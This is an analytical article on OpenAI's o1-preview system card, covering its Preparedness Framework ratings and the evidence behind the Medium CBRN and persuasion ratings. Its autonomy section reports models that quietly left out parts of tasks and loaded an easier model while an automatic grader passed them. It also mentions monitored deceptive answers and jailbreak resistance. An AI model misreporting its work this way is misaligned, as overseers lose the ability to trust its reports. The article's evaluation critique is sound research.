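# OpenAI's o1-preview system card: the Preparedness Framework ratings and the first Medium for CBRN

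## The September 2024 card and the risk scale it used

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released two language models, o1-preview and o1-mini. It had trained both with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results, to work through a problem in a long written chain of reasoning before answering. o1-preview was an early version of o1, while o1-mini was faster and particularly good at code. OpenAI published a system card alongside the models, which is a document that describes a developer's safety testing and its results.

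In this card, OpenAI (2024) rated both models Medium, on its own four-step scale, for the risk of helping someone create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) threats. This was the company's first Medium rating for CBRN. A month earlier, the *GPT-4o System Card* had rated its previous flagship model Low.

The risk ratings are in section 4 of the o1 card, "Preparedness Framework Evaluations", which takes up roughly half of the card's about forty pages, excluding references. Section 3 covers whether the models refuse harmful requests, resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals), invent facts or stereotype people. On OpenAI's harder refusal test, o1-preview gave safe answers 93.4% of the time, against 71.3% for GPT-4o, yet its CBRN rating was one step higher than GPT-4o's. Both results are possible because refusal tests measure how a model responds to harmful requests,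 while most of the tests in section 4 measure how much it could help if it complied.

Anyone who wants to check o1-preview's ratings needs the PDF dated 12 September 2024. OpenAI's web page for the card (OpenAI, 2024) now shows a revision dated 5 December 2024, which covers the full o1 model and has different numbers. For example, an automated monitor for deceptive answers flagged 0.79% of o1-preview's responses in the September document and 0.17% of o1's in the December one.

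OpenAI gave o1-preview and o1-mini identical ratings, both before and after the safety measures that it calls mitigations:

| Category | Before mitigation | After mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Medium | Medium |
| Persuasion | Medium | Medium |
| Cybersecurity | Low | Low |
| Model autonomy | Low | Low |
| **Overall** | **Medium** | **Medium** |

### The framework of December 2023

The categories and levels come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a policy dated 18 December 2023 for tracking catastrophic risks from the company's models. OpenAI opened the policy by acknowledging that the scientific study of these risks "has fallen far short of where we need to be". Aleksander Madry, the company's head of preparedness, told a reporter that day, "We really need to have science" (Axios, *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk*, 2023).

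The framework defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or severely harm or kill many people, though OpenAI did not specify how many. The definition includes human extinction as well as much smaller disasters.

OpenAI chose four categories to track. Cybersecurity covers using a model to break into or disrupt computer systems. CBRN covers help with creating chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Persuasion covers content that changes what people believe or do, including deception and social engineering. Model autonomy covers a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself or improve itself without human help. OpenAI considered the four a minimal set of "tripwires", meaning that any catastrophe it could reasonably envision would set off at least one of them. It also promised to keep looking for "unknown unknowns"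 and gave them their own row in its sample results table. The o1 card rates only the four named categories.

Each category has four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. Low means that the category is "not yet a significant problem", and Critical is the maximum level of concern. The definitions of Medium and High describe what a model can do, or what a person can do with its help, and rarely use numbers. In CBRN, for example, one way a model can move from Medium to High is by helping people with basic training, rather than only experts. The definition of Medium in cybersecurity does include a number, a doubling of an attacker's speed on key tasks, but OpenAI gave it only as an example.

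OpenAI called its thresholds for Medium and above "speculative", so it left the details of the tests to a Scorecard, a table of risk levels by category that it intended to update often. The Scorecard in the 2023 document is a mock-up, with placeholders of the form "X% vs Y%" where the test results would go. An early outside reader was glad that the framework existed and found it better than expected, but complained in *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework* that it was "very vague" in several places and that its Critical thresholds seemed too high.

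The Beta scale lasted about sixteen months, until a new version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* replaced it in April 2025 and cut the tracked categories to three. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* was the first to apply the new version.

### Before and after mitigation

In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI committed to running the same tests on two versions of each model, one without safety measures and one with them. The score before mitigation guides security, because anyone who steals a model gets its dangerous abilities, even if the public version refuses to use them. It also shows which mitigations the company needs to build. The score after mitigation is for the version that users would get, and OpenAI described it as the "net output" of capability growth and safety work.

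OpenAI expected the post-mitigation score to be lower in most cases. In its mock-up, persuasion and autonomy both fall from Medium to Low. But the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews the evidence, gave the o1 models the same levels before and after mitigation "to err on the side of caution". Their safety training therefore did not lower their ratings. Other results in the card suggest that this was sensible. When outside testers used automated tools to rework requests that the models had at first refused, o1-preview resisted 44% of the time and o1-mini 15%.

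The pre-mitigation scores in the left-hand column of the table are not a clean measurement of the models with every safeguard removed. OpenAI describes the pre-mitigation models as research versions with different post-training (the later training that shapes a model's behaviour) and without the additional safety training that went into its launch candidates. In an appendix, OpenAI reports both versions' results on its standard refusal test, which covers twelve kinds of harmful content. On one kind of sexual content, 57% of the pre-mitigation o1-preview's answers were safe, against 97% for the launch version, but on requests about violent wrongdoing, 92% of its answers were already safe. The pre-mitigation o1-mini scored 98% or better in all twelve categories, almost the same as the version with full safety training. These results do not undermine the CBRN results, because none of the twelve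 categories is specifically about biological weapons and the pre-mitigation models did answer OpenAI's biology questions at length.

For section 4 of the system card, OpenAI tested a near-final version of the post-mitigation o1-preview. The version it released did slightly better on several tests. The near-final model solved 2.5% of professional-level hacking puzzles, and the final one solved 7.3%. OpenAI reported both figures and left the cybersecurity rating at Low. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, citing the Financial Times, reported that a former technical employee called testing intermediate versions bad practice. OpenAI replied that the versions it tests are nearly identical to the final ones.

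### The "worst known case"

OpenAI's most demanding promise in the framework was to measure pre-mitigation risk on a "worst known case" model. It would test base models with tailored prompts and also "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector", with no mitigations in place. A model's score on a dangerous task depends a good deal on how much effort testers put into improving its performance. Better prompts raise the score, and so does scaffolding, software that lets a model use tools and work in many steps. Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on examples of one kind of task, can also raise it.

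Nine months later, OpenAI wrote that for o1 it tested "a variety of methods" to draw out the models' capabilities, "including custom model training, scaffolding, and prompting where relevant". The phrase "where relevant" lets OpenAI decide when a specially trained version is relevant, and the card doesn't list the tests for which it made one.

Section 4 describes scaffolding that included a hacking toolkit, with up to 60 rounds of tool use per attempt, and a web-browsing harness from an outside company called Ranger. Evidence of fine-tuning is much harder to find. The only model labeled "fine-tuned" in the results is GPT-4o, in a table of laboratory-automation tasks. OpenAI's earlier card for GPT-4o was more explicit. It described a research-only version specially trained to answer biologically risky questions without refusing, and OpenAI compared people using that version with people who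 had only the internet.

OpenAI also judged it "likely" that better prompts, more computing time per answer or fine-tuning would raise the o1 models' scores on a software-engineering test. METR, a research nonprofit that tested the models' autonomous abilities before release, believed that o1-preview and o1-mini could perform better than its results showed if they were given a small amount of fine-tuning. A worst-known-case test is supposed to include such improvements. OpenAI probably did not build misuse-specific versions of o1-preview for most of these tests, since it would presumably have labelled them as it did with GPT-4o, but its wording leaves this uncertain.

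Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher whom the company thanks in the card as a Preparedness collaborator, could not tell from the public reports whether OpenAI was testing task-specific versions of its models, as it had committed to do. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, he wrote that OpenAI was the only company to have made this commitment, and he called the vision "truly laudable". According to The Decoder, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had run such tests only on older, less capable models. OpenAI replied that no standard requires fine-tuning and that it follows best practice and documents it openly. This defence is weaker because OpenAI had set itself the requirement in 2023. The April 2025 framework dropped it, a change Adler criticised in public, according to Fortune (2025).

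### From a test result to a rating

To rate a risk, OpenAI's Preparedness team first runs a test and compares the result with an "indicator", which links scores on that test to a possible risk level. If a score meets the indicator's threshold, or looks close to meeting it, the Safety Advisory Group analyses the data further. The group then sets a level for the whole category, so crossing a threshold does not determine the level by itself.

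Some tests in the card do not count toward the risk ratings. OpenAI calls them contextual evaluations and runs them only for background on what a model can do. One is QuantBench, a set of 25 reasoning puzzles in the style of the competitions that trading firms use to find talent. On a multiple-choice version with five options, o1-mini got about half of them right and GPT-4o got 32%. Persuasion is a rated category, but two of its four tests are also contextual, so not every chart in section 4 is evidence for a rating.

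OpenAI published many test scores but gave almost no indication of which score would have meant which risk level. Scores of 2.5% and 7.3% on the hacking puzzles were both rated Low because neither model advances real hacking "sufficiently" to reach Medium, but a reader cannot tell whether 20% would have been enough. OpenAI comes closest to publishing a threshold in persuasion, where it treats a score above the 95th percentile of human writers as clear superhuman performance, but it does not say which risk level such a score would imply.

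At least some of these thresholds existed inside the company. The persuasion ratings in OpenAI's GPT-4o card rest on "pre-registered thresholds", which the company fixed before it ran the study, but the numbers do not appear beside the results. The 2023 framework left the details to the Scorecard, the sample Scorecard had placeholders instead of numbers, and the o1 card gave scores without the thresholds to compare them with. Outsiders can check whether a rating is plausible given the verbal definitions, but they cannot recompute it. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* makes the same complaint about the biology results and asks what evidence led the company to conclude that o1-preview could not meaningfully help novices with hands-on laboratory work.

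Readers can repeat only the final step of the rating, which combines four category levels into one overall level. The overall rating is the highest level in any category. The 2023 framework implies this rule without stating it explicitly. Its commitments take effect when any one category becomes more severe, because capabilities in different areas may not rise together. OpenAI stated the rule in the GPT-4o card and attributed it to the framework. GPT-4o was rated Medium overall because it was borderline Medium for persuasion, though it was Low in every other category.

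A Medium in one category makes the overall rating Medium, and a second Medium doesn't raise it. o1-preview would have been Medium overall on persuasion alone. GPT-4o had the same overall rating, so anyone who compared only the overall ratings would have missed the change in CBRN. The rule also treats the categories as separate, although OpenAI acknowledged in the framework that they are likely to interact. A model that is both moderately persuasive and moderately useful to a weapons expert gets the same overall rating as a model that is only one of these.

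## Why the CBRN rating rose from Low to Medium

OpenAI's 2023 framework bases its CBRN ratings on who could create a threat with the model's help and whether that threat would be known or new. The baseline for that help is what people can already get from textbooks and search engines.

| Level | What a model at this level can do |
|---|---|
| Low | Provide information about as useful as textbooks and search engines |
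| Medium | Help existing experts enough to increase their ability to create a known threat |
| High | Enable an expert to develop a novel threat, or help people with basic training (such as an introductory undergraduate biology course) enough that they can create a threat |
| Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, help anyone at all to create a known one, or carry out the whole production process without human intervention when connected to tools and equipment |

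A model can reach Medium even if everything it gives experts is available elsewhere. In explaining the threshold, OpenAI mentions models that let people learn critical information faster, or that explain variations on a step more flexibly than existing resources. It considered the added risk limited because the people being helped already have expertise and a reputation. The High threshold covers models that would help far more people, which OpenAI wrote "requires drastic action".

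OpenAI rated o1-preview and o1-mini Medium for CBRN because the models could help experts with "the operational planning of reproducing a known biological threat". This reason closely matches the 2023 definition of Medium, although planning is only part of creating a threat.

### GPT-4o's Low and the claim of a first

OpenAI seems to have published only one earlier CBRN rating for a real model, GPT-4o's Low, so o1-preview's Medium is the first in comparison with just that rating. OpenAI released GPT-4o's system card with a scorecard, but the cards for GPT-4 and its image-reading version came out before the framework existed.

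DailyAI's *o1 is smarter but more deceptive with a “medium” danger level* described the Medium rating as a first for CBRN. Firstpost's *OpenAI's o1 model aka Strawberry can create bioweapons, comes with ‘medium risk’* (2024) and Benzinga's *ChatGPT Creator OpenAI Says Its Latest Models Pose Bioweapons Creation Risk* called it the highest risk level OpenAI had ever assigned, but it only tied the Medium that GPT-4o already had for persuasion. Firstpost's headline also greatly overstates the rating, which concerns help to people who are already experts.

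GPT-4o's Low rating came from a more rigorous experiment than any in the o1 card. OpenAI randomly assigned experts and novices to answer questions about creating a biological threat with help from the internet, GPT-4o, or a research version of GPT-4o that didn't refuse requests. It wrote the questions and marking scheme with Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy experienced with dangerous biological agents in national security work. OpenAI compared the groups' pass rates and concluded that GPT-4o did not help enough to reach Medium.

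The pass rates are not especially reassuring. Luca Righetti, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, read OpenAI's chart as showing that novices scored about 20–30% with the internet and 50–70% with GPT-4o's help. If he read it correctly, GPT-4o already helped novices a great deal with written questions.

### The evidence for Medium

OpenAI ran six biology evaluations on the o1 models. Most of the evidence on how much the models help experts comes from pre-mitigation versions, because the safety-trained versions consistently refused to answer questions about some stages of creating a biological threat.

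OpenAI divides the creation of a biological threat into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. One evaluation used long-form questions about these stages, again written with Gryphon Scientific, and OpenAI averaged each model's accuracy over 200 trials. Both o1 models did poorly on ideation but well on the other four stages, where they often did far better than GPT-4o.

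The pre-mitigation o1-preview graded these answers, so it was marking its own work. OpenAI checked the grades against a biosecurity expert's judgement and adjusted the marking scheme in response, but did not report how often the expert and the model agreed. A detailed marking scheme limits how much a model can inflate its own grades. Even so, the test only compares models with each other, so it doesn't measure whether a model helps more than existing resources do, which is what the definition of Medium is about.

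OpenAI came closer to that question when it asked 44 biology experts to compare models' answers with those of human experts. They made 5,575 comparisons, about 127 each. In each one, an evaluator chose which answer was more accurate, which was easier to understand, and which procedure would be easier to carry out in a laboratory. OpenAI picked the human answers at random from the three highest-scoring answers by experts with internet access in the GPT-4o study, and formatted them to control for differences in style.

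| How often the model's answer won | GPT-4o | o1-mini | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 51.5% | 67.4% | 72.4% |
| Ease of understanding | 61.2% | 50.6% | 69.5% |
| Ease of carrying out | 54.1% | 79.6% | 74.3% |

GPT-4o was about level with the experts on accuracy, which fits its Low rating. o1-preview beat the experts, who had internet access, nearly three times in four. This is the best numerical evidence in the card of a change between the two models.

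The comparison is based only on written answers. The evaluators judged how easy a procedure looked, and nobody carried one out. o1-mini did better than o1-preview on ease of execution but worse on accuracy, and a procedure can look easy because it leaves out the hard parts. The comparison also doesn't measure how much an expert improves by using the model.

OpenAI gave six biology experts access to o1-preview for a week while they answered long-form questions. All six said it was significantly useful beyond what the internet offered and sped up their searches. Two said it significantly helped them get information they wouldn't have found online. But the experts also reported that the model often invented citations and struggled with details in very long protocols, and some preferred the internet for narrow questions.

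This test comes closest to the definition of Medium because it involves experts, a model and a comparison with existing resources. In its overview of the evaluations, OpenAI said the purpose was to find out how well experts perform "with model assistance vs. without", but it reported only what the experts thought of the model. The card includes no scores for the six experts, with or without o1-preview, and no control group. Six is also a small sample, and people can overestimate how much a tool helps them, especially one that writes fluently.

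In its 2023 mock Scorecard, OpenAI had outlined a better test than it used for o1-preview. The test would compare biologists using a search engine with biologists using a search engine plus a model, and a second version would use undergraduates. The GPT-4o study had a similar design. OpenAI therefore raised the rating to Medium on weaker experimental evidence than it had used to keep GPT-4o at Low.

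Medium was probably the right rating anyway. Saving experts time counts towards a Medium rating, and all six experts reported that o1-preview did so. The 44 evaluators also usually preferred its answers to those of experts with internet access. A controlled trial would have measured the size of the effect.

### Tests with little bearing on Medium

The laboratory-automation evaluation tested whether models could do computer tasks that a human laboratory assistant might do, such as ordering DNA. OpenAI ran each task ten times. The near-final o1-preview downloaded a file from a public database every time but failed the other two tasks attempted with the same software. With Ranger's web-browsing harness, it placed an order once in ten attempts, while o1-mini succeeded every time. The pre-mitigation versions of both models failed every task.

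OpenAI concluded that models could not yet automate this kind of work. It judged GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, the most capable of those it tested, so the results probably depend more on skill with a browser than on knowledge of biology. Automation matters mainly for the Critical rating, and one way for a model to reach that rating is to complete the whole process by itself.

Three multiple-choice tests covered practical laboratory knowledge. Two came from LAB-Bench, a public set of biology tests. ProtocolQA has 108 questions about fixing faulty laboratory protocols, and Cloning Scenarios has 33 questions about multi-step work with DNA. The third test, written with Gryphon Scientific, covered tacit knowledge, which people usually learn from colleagues or from trying a procedure themselves. OpenAI scored each model's most common answer across 32 attempts.

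| Test | GPT-4o | o1-mini | o1-preview, near-final | o1-preview, pre-mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | 57.4% | 67.6% | 73.1% | 74.5% |
| Cloning Scenarios | 39.4% | 39.4% | 36.4% | 39.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 69.1% |

The o1-mini column shows scores for the post-mitigation model. The pre-mitigation model scored 63.9%, 39.4% and 70.0%. The final o1-preview scored 81% on ProtocolQA, and OpenAI gave no final score for the other two tests.

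Only ProtocolQA shows a clear improvement over GPT-4o. OpenAI wrote that the pre-mitigation o1-preview and o1-mini did "non-trivially" better than GPT-4o on tacit knowledge, but the scores don't clearly show this. In August, OpenAI had reported 69% for GPT-4o on what appears to be the same set, using the most common of 10 answers instead of 32. The gap between GPT-4o's two scores is about as large as the gap between GPT-4o and o1-preview in the September card.

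The Medium for CBRN is in practice a rating for biology, because none of the six evaluations covers chemical, radiological or nuclear threats. OpenAI concentrated on biology because it considers this the area of catastrophic risk with the lowest barriers to entry. It also ran background tests that included chemistry, but left the results out of the system card. In an appendix, outside testers reported that o1-preview did not consistently refuse requests about dangerous chemicals. They did not consider this a significant risk because the model could not plan the synthesis.

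### Why OpenAI did not choose High

OpenAI's brief explanation for not rating the models High is that they do not enable non-experts to create biological threats, because this "requires hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace". The explanation matters a lot because, under the framework, a High rating would have required further safeguards before release.

OpenAI's statement about non-experts covers only one of the two ways to reach High. The other is enabling an expert to develop a novel threat, and OpenAI did not discuss whether o1-preview could do that. The models' weak results on ideation might be relevant, but OpenAI did not make that argument or describe the ideation questions. "Non-experts" is also a looser category than "anyone with basic training". Someone who has taken a biology course may have spent time in a laboratory and need less help than a complete beginner.

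OpenAI was developing hands-on laboratory evaluations with Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, but released o1-preview without any results from them. In the meantime, it used the LAB-Bench questions as an "early indicator".

In October 2024, Righetti argued that these substitutes could not support OpenAI's conclusion. He reasoned that a test can rule out a danger only if it is clearly easier than the dangerous task and the model clearly fails it. If the model passes, it may or may not be able to do the dangerous task. For example, a model that cannot fix a written protocol when given a list of possible answers will presumably struggle to coach a beginner through a failed experiment.

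ProtocolQA is plausibly easier than coaching a beginner, but o1-preview did not clearly fail it. The final model scored 81%, and OpenAI did not mention that human experts with internet access scored about 79% in a study by the benchmark's creators. On 108 questions, the difference is about two answers, which suggests that o1-preview did about as well as the experts. Righetti also cited BioLP-bench, another troubleshooting test, on which GPT-4o scored 17%, o1-preview 36% and human experts an estimated 38%, though those experts were graduate students.

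The tacit-knowledge test has no published human score, so a result of 67% or 69% might be far below experts' scores or similar to theirs. Righetti pointed out that well-known multiple-choice tests contain many faulty questions, so even a perfect expert might not get close to 100%.

Cloning Scenarios is the only one of the three with a clear gap between o1-preview and human experts, who score about 60% with specialised software, compared with about 20% for guessing. But the test is meant to measure whether models can assist professional biologists, and some threats may not require such difficult work, so a model could fail it and still be useful to a beginner.

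Righetti was also suspicious of this test's scores because four of the five that OpenAI published are exactly 39.4%. He thought there were 41 questions and wondered whether something had gone wrong with the measurement. The card gives the number of questions as 33, and 13 right answers out of 33 is 39.4%. No whole number of right answers out of 41 gives that figure. The remaining score, 36.4%, is 12 out of 33. It is still a coincidence that four versions got 13 right, but a modest one for related models answering the same few questions. The larger problem is that the test is imprecise. Each question is worth three percentage points, so a model could improve noticeably without the test showing it.

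Righetti also objected that OpenAI had tested the models alone, although the framework concerns what a person could do with a model's help. A beginner can break a problem into parts, ask follow-up questions and check answers elsewhere. He read GPT-4o's unaided score in the o1 card's chart of long-form questions as close to zero, although novices using GPT-4o had done well in August. He acknowledged that OpenAI might have changed the questions or the marking in between. Software tools could also help, but the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, found in a pilot study that they had no clear effect on Cloning Scenarios.

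The outside scientists who tested o1-preview for OpenAI gave another reason for doubt. According to OpenAI's summary in an appendix to the card, they thought the model was significantly better than existing models at proposing and explaining biological laboratory protocols "comprehensive enough for novices". They were assessing scientific work in general and had not tested whether novices could follow the protocols. They also found that the model could not design DNA constructs without external tools.

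Their remark does not contradict OpenAI's claim about hands-on skill, since a beginner with a good protocol can still fail in the lab. But a model rates High if its help enables people with basic training to create a CBRN threat, and clear instructions are a form of help. Righetti could not tell from the published tests whether o1-preview deserved a High rating, and he doubted that OpenAI could either.

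### What later tests found about novices

OpenAI soon became less confident that its models were far from High. In February 2025, it still gave a Medium rating to deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, but wrote in the system card that several biology tests showed its models were close to being able to help novices create known threats. That June, Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, expected "some of the successors of our o3 (reasoning model)" to reach High.

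In July 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent, a system that can operate a computer for its user, a High rating for biological and chemical risk. It did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the system could help novices cause such harm. This shifted the burden of proof from September 2024, when OpenAI rated o1-preview Medium although its tests did not rule out High.

The most direct evidence on hands-on skill came in February 2026, when Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial with 153 novices in a laboratory. Among those with access to AI models from mid-2025, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. These percentages fit four people out of 77 and five out of 76. So few people finished in either group that the trial cannot rule out that the models gave some help, but it is strong evidence that they could not turn most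 beginners into competent laboratory workers.

Those models were newer than o1-preview, so OpenAI was probably right in 2024 that a lack of hands-on skill would stop most novices. But it had no comparable trial at the time, and the multiple-choice tests it relied on could not have shown whether this was true.

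## Persuasion at Medium, cybersecurity and autonomy at Low

In the other three categories, o1-preview and o1-mini got the same ratings as GPT-4o. The Low rating for autonomy is the most doubtful of the three, because o1-preview arguably met one of the framework's two conditions for Medium.

### Persuasion

In the 2023 framework, OpenAI defined the persuasion levels by the kind of human persuasion a model can match. A Low model is about as persuasive as a low-quality article. A Medium model matches typical human content, such as an op-ed from a reputable news source or a conversation with a randomly chosen person. A High model matches a "country-wide change agent" who could dramatically affect elections, though OpenAI gave no example of one.

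Strong persuasion usually takes a lot of human effort, but a model can produce text at its own level for almost nothing. This worried OpenAI even at Medium, although the world is already full of typical human writing. OpenAI compared it to hiring "a large, very cheap, and moderately skilled workforce", which could help with biased journalism, election campaigns or scams.

The main test for o1 used r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with four million members where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. OpenAI collected posts and persuasive human replies from the forum, then had models write their own replies. Human evaluators rated the replies for persuasiveness from 1 to 5, producing 3,000 ratings. A model's score is the probability that a random reply it wrote is rated higher than a random human reply, so a score of 50% means the model is about as persuasive as the human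 writers.

In a second test, people compared two short political messages, one from an o1 model and one from GPT-4o, as if they were reading them on social media. Both messages came from the same prompt and supported the same side. Different prompts called for different styles, including sarcasm, disparagement and logical argument.

| Model | ChangeMyView score | Win rate against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
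| GPT-3.5 | 50.2% | – |
| GPT-4o | 78.1% | – |
| o1-mini, pre-mitigation | 68.4% | 48.3% |
| o1-mini, post-mitigation | 69.5% | 46.8% |
| o1-preview, pre-mitigation | 75.7% | 48.8% |
| o1-preview, near-final | 81.8% | 53.9% |

These scores easily support a Medium rating, since even GPT-3.5, a much older model, matched the human writers. But the scores don't show a clear improvement over GPT-4o. The near-final o1-preview was only slightly more persuasive, and o1-mini did worse than GPT-4o on both tests.

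The version of o1-preview with safety training scored higher than the version without it on both persuasion tests, and OpenAI did not explain why. Perhaps the later training also improved the model's writing.

Neither test measured whether anyone changed their mind. On the forum, the person who posted an opinion can award a "delta" to a reply that changed it, but OpenAI's evaluators graded arguments about other people's opinions.

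OpenAI had tested GPT-4o more directly, by comparing how AI-written articles and chatbots affected participants' opinions on political topics with the effects of articles by professional writers. The AI content was not more persuasive overall, but it did better in three of twelve cases, which OpenAI said "marginally" crossed the threshold for Medium.

GPT-4o's voice version stayed at Low for persuasion. In a study of more than 3,800 people, its conversations shifted opinions 65% as much as conversations with a human did, and its audio clips shifted them 78% as much as clips recorded by humans. A week later, the effect was 0.8% for the conversations and slightly negative for the clips.

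OpenAI did not rate o1 High for persuasion because the models "do not outperform top human writers". The ChangeMyView scores are consistent with this, since o1-preview failed to beat almost one in five human replies. A writer at that level probably could not sway national politics. But a higher score would not have shown that o1-preview could, because the test compared it with Reddit users.

The two contextual evaluations for persuasion were games between models. In MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist and tries to get a payment from GPT-4o, which is told it has just received $100 and should use the money rationally. Over 1,000 conversations, the pre-mitigation o1-preview got a payment 25.8% of the time, compared with 1.1% for GPT-4o in the same role. It collected 4.6% of the $100,000 available, or about $18 per payment. The near-final version got a payment 11.6% of the time, and OpenAI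 attributed the drop mainly to refusals.

In MakeMeSay, a model tries to get GPT-4o to say a codeword, such as "crate", without GPT-4o correctly guessing the word afterwards. Both versions of o1-preview won about half of their games, while GPT-4o won 26.2%. Playing this game doesn't break OpenAI's rules, so refusals distort the comparison less.

The gains over GPT-4o were much larger in the two games than in the tests that counted toward the rating. OpenAI had good reason to exclude the games, since tricking GPT-4o into typing "crate" may have little to do with tricking a person. Still, the results suggest that o1-preview's advantage might be larger in a conversation than in a single written message. The definition of Medium includes conversations, but OpenAI reported no test of o1's conversations with people.

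In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues later reported that AI changed people's attitudes more than laypeople or elite competitive debaters did. They also recruited 19 professional canvassers from a British firm, who had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers. The AI beat them by 5.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 7.5) and also persuaded people to donate more to charity.

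This study shows that "top human" performance is a realistic level for AI to pass, at least in text conversations. It came out almost two years after o1-preview, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI rated that model too low. By then persuasion was no longer one of OpenAI's tracked categories.

### Cybersecurity

In cybersecurity, OpenAI defined a model as Low risk if it gives attackers meaningful help only with non-programming work, such as translation, and can't meaningfully carry out parts of an attack itself. A Medium-risk model makes human attackers much more productive, for example by more than doubling their speed on key tasks. These tasks include turning a known weakness into a working attack, moving through a network and avoiding detection.

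With tools, a model rated High for cybersecurity can find and demonstrate valuable new attacks on well-defended systems by itself, or carry out a whole operation if someone gives it a detailed strategy.

OpenAI tested the o1 models on more than a hundred "capture the flag" challenges, which are competition hacking puzzles where the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text, called the flag. For the university-level and professional-level puzzles, OpenAI's in-house expert chose ones that needed at least two steps of exploitation and could not be solved by copying a textbook example. The models had 12 attempts at each puzzle.

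| Puzzles solved | GPT-4o | o1-mini | o1-preview, near-final | o1-preview, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 19% | 28.7% | 26.7% | 43.0% |
| University | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Professional | 1% | 3.9% | 2.5% | 7.3% |

The GPT-4o figures come from its August card. In that test, OpenAI allowed only 10 attempts and half as many rounds of tool use, so the comparison is rough. The largest improvement was on the high-school puzzles, which OpenAI doesn't use in its risk evaluations.

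The models did better on professional puzzles than on university ones, which seems strange. OpenAI explained that the professional set was much larger and more varied, and that most of the models' solutions were shortcuts the organisers had not foreseen. o1-preview also once reached its goal in a way OpenAI had not intended.

None of these results measures how much faster a human attacker could work with o1-preview. To measure that, OpenAI would have needed to compare people working with and without the model. A model's solo score can understate or overstate how much it helps an attacker. Suppose an expert needs ten hours to build an attack, and a model can do six hours of that work but always gets stuck on one step. The model would score zero if the attack were set as a puzzle, yet it would cut the expert's time to four hours. Another model might solve many puzzles but be little use against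 a real company, where an attacker has to stay hidden and there is no planted flag to find.

The first possibility is a real concern for o1-preview. OpenAI observed that the models "often have good insights" but sometimes carry them out poorly. A skilled attacker could take those insights and carry them out well.

Puzzles that a model attempts alone are better evidence about the High rating, because a model rated High can work without human intervention. A model that solves no university-level puzzles in 12 attempts is very unlikely to break into hardened targets by itself.

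OpenAI's 2023 mock Scorecard listed tests that fit the definition of Medium better. One would measure how much ChatGPT raised people's scores in a hacking competition, and another how many more bugs cybersecurity professionals found on badly configured servers with a model's help. OpenAI reported neither for o1.

The Low rating may still have been correct. Nothing in the card suggests that o1-preview doubled anyone's speed, though OpenAI didn't present evidence that it fell short of this. The puzzle scores needed for Medium were evidently high. In its system card for o3-mini, a small reasoning model released in January 2025, OpenAI (2025) reported that the model solved 21% of both the university and the professional puzzles, and still rated it Low.

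### Model autonomy

OpenAI's definition of Medium for autonomy has two parts, and a model needs to meet only one of them.

| Level | What a model at this level can do |
|---|---|
| Low | Take individual actions when someone explicitly tells it to |
| Medium | Reliably complete varied chains of actions and acquire resources, such as by renting a server or doing a freelance job; or, with basic scaffolding, carry out well-specified coding tasks in a standalone or toy repository (a small practice codebase) |
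| High | Carry out open-ended, novel machine-learning tasks in a real production codebase that would be a significant step towards improving itself |

The agentic tasks in the o1 card match the first part of the Medium definition well. OpenAI gave the models three main tasks. One was to open an account with a cloud provider and start a machine with a powerful graphics processor. Another was to get the freely available language model Mistral 7B running on a server. The hardest was to write a web server that gave users access to a language model and authenticated them through the Bitcoin network. OpenAI also tested easier versions and individual steps, such as creating a Bitcoin wallet.

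The models did well on many of the smaller steps but failed all three main tasks. An automatic grader initially passed a few attempts, but when OpenAI inspected them by hand, it found that the models had left out major parts of the work without saying so. In several cases, they had loaded an easier model in place of Mistral 7B. OpenAI counted all of these attempts as failures.

Refusals also lowered some scores. For example, the near-final o1-preview often refused to rebuild OpenAI's own interface. OpenAI partly dealt with this by plotting the better-scoring version of each model, with or without safety training.

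These failures are good evidence that the models could not reliably chain actions and acquire resources. Outside testing by METR was consistent with this. METR found that the models did not exceed the best public model it had evaluated, though it could not confidently put an upper limit on their abilities.

The coding results are harder to reconcile with a Low rating. OpenAI gave the models 97 multiple-choice questions and 18 coding problems based on its interviews for research engineers. Pre-mitigation o1-preview scored 80.4% on the multiple-choice questions, compared with 59.8% for GPT-4o, and beat GPT-4o by 15 percentage points on the coding problems when each model had one attempt.

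OpenAI cautioned that interview questions take about an hour, whereas real machine-learning research takes months or years. This difference is a good reason not to rate the models High, but it matters much less for Medium, which requires only well-specified tasks in a toy repository.

OpenAI also used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from software projects on GitHub. The model gets the code and a description of the problem, and has to write a fix without seeing the tests that will check it.

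| Model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33.2% |
| o1-mini, pre-mitigation | 31.6% |
| o1-mini, post-mitigation | 35.8% |
| o1-preview, pre-mitigation | 38.4% |
| o1-preview, near-final | 28.4% |
| o1-preview, final | 41.4% |

OpenAI noted the final model's higher score but wrote that it did not change the classification.

Real software projects are usually much harder to work on than toy ones, so a model that can fix about two-fifths of the problems in this set can very probably complete well-specified tasks in a small practice codebase. OpenAI also used a freely available scaffold, the open-source program Agentless, to guide the model through writing a fix. o1-preview therefore seems to qualify for Medium on a literal reading of the framework, and GPT-4o may have qualified too.

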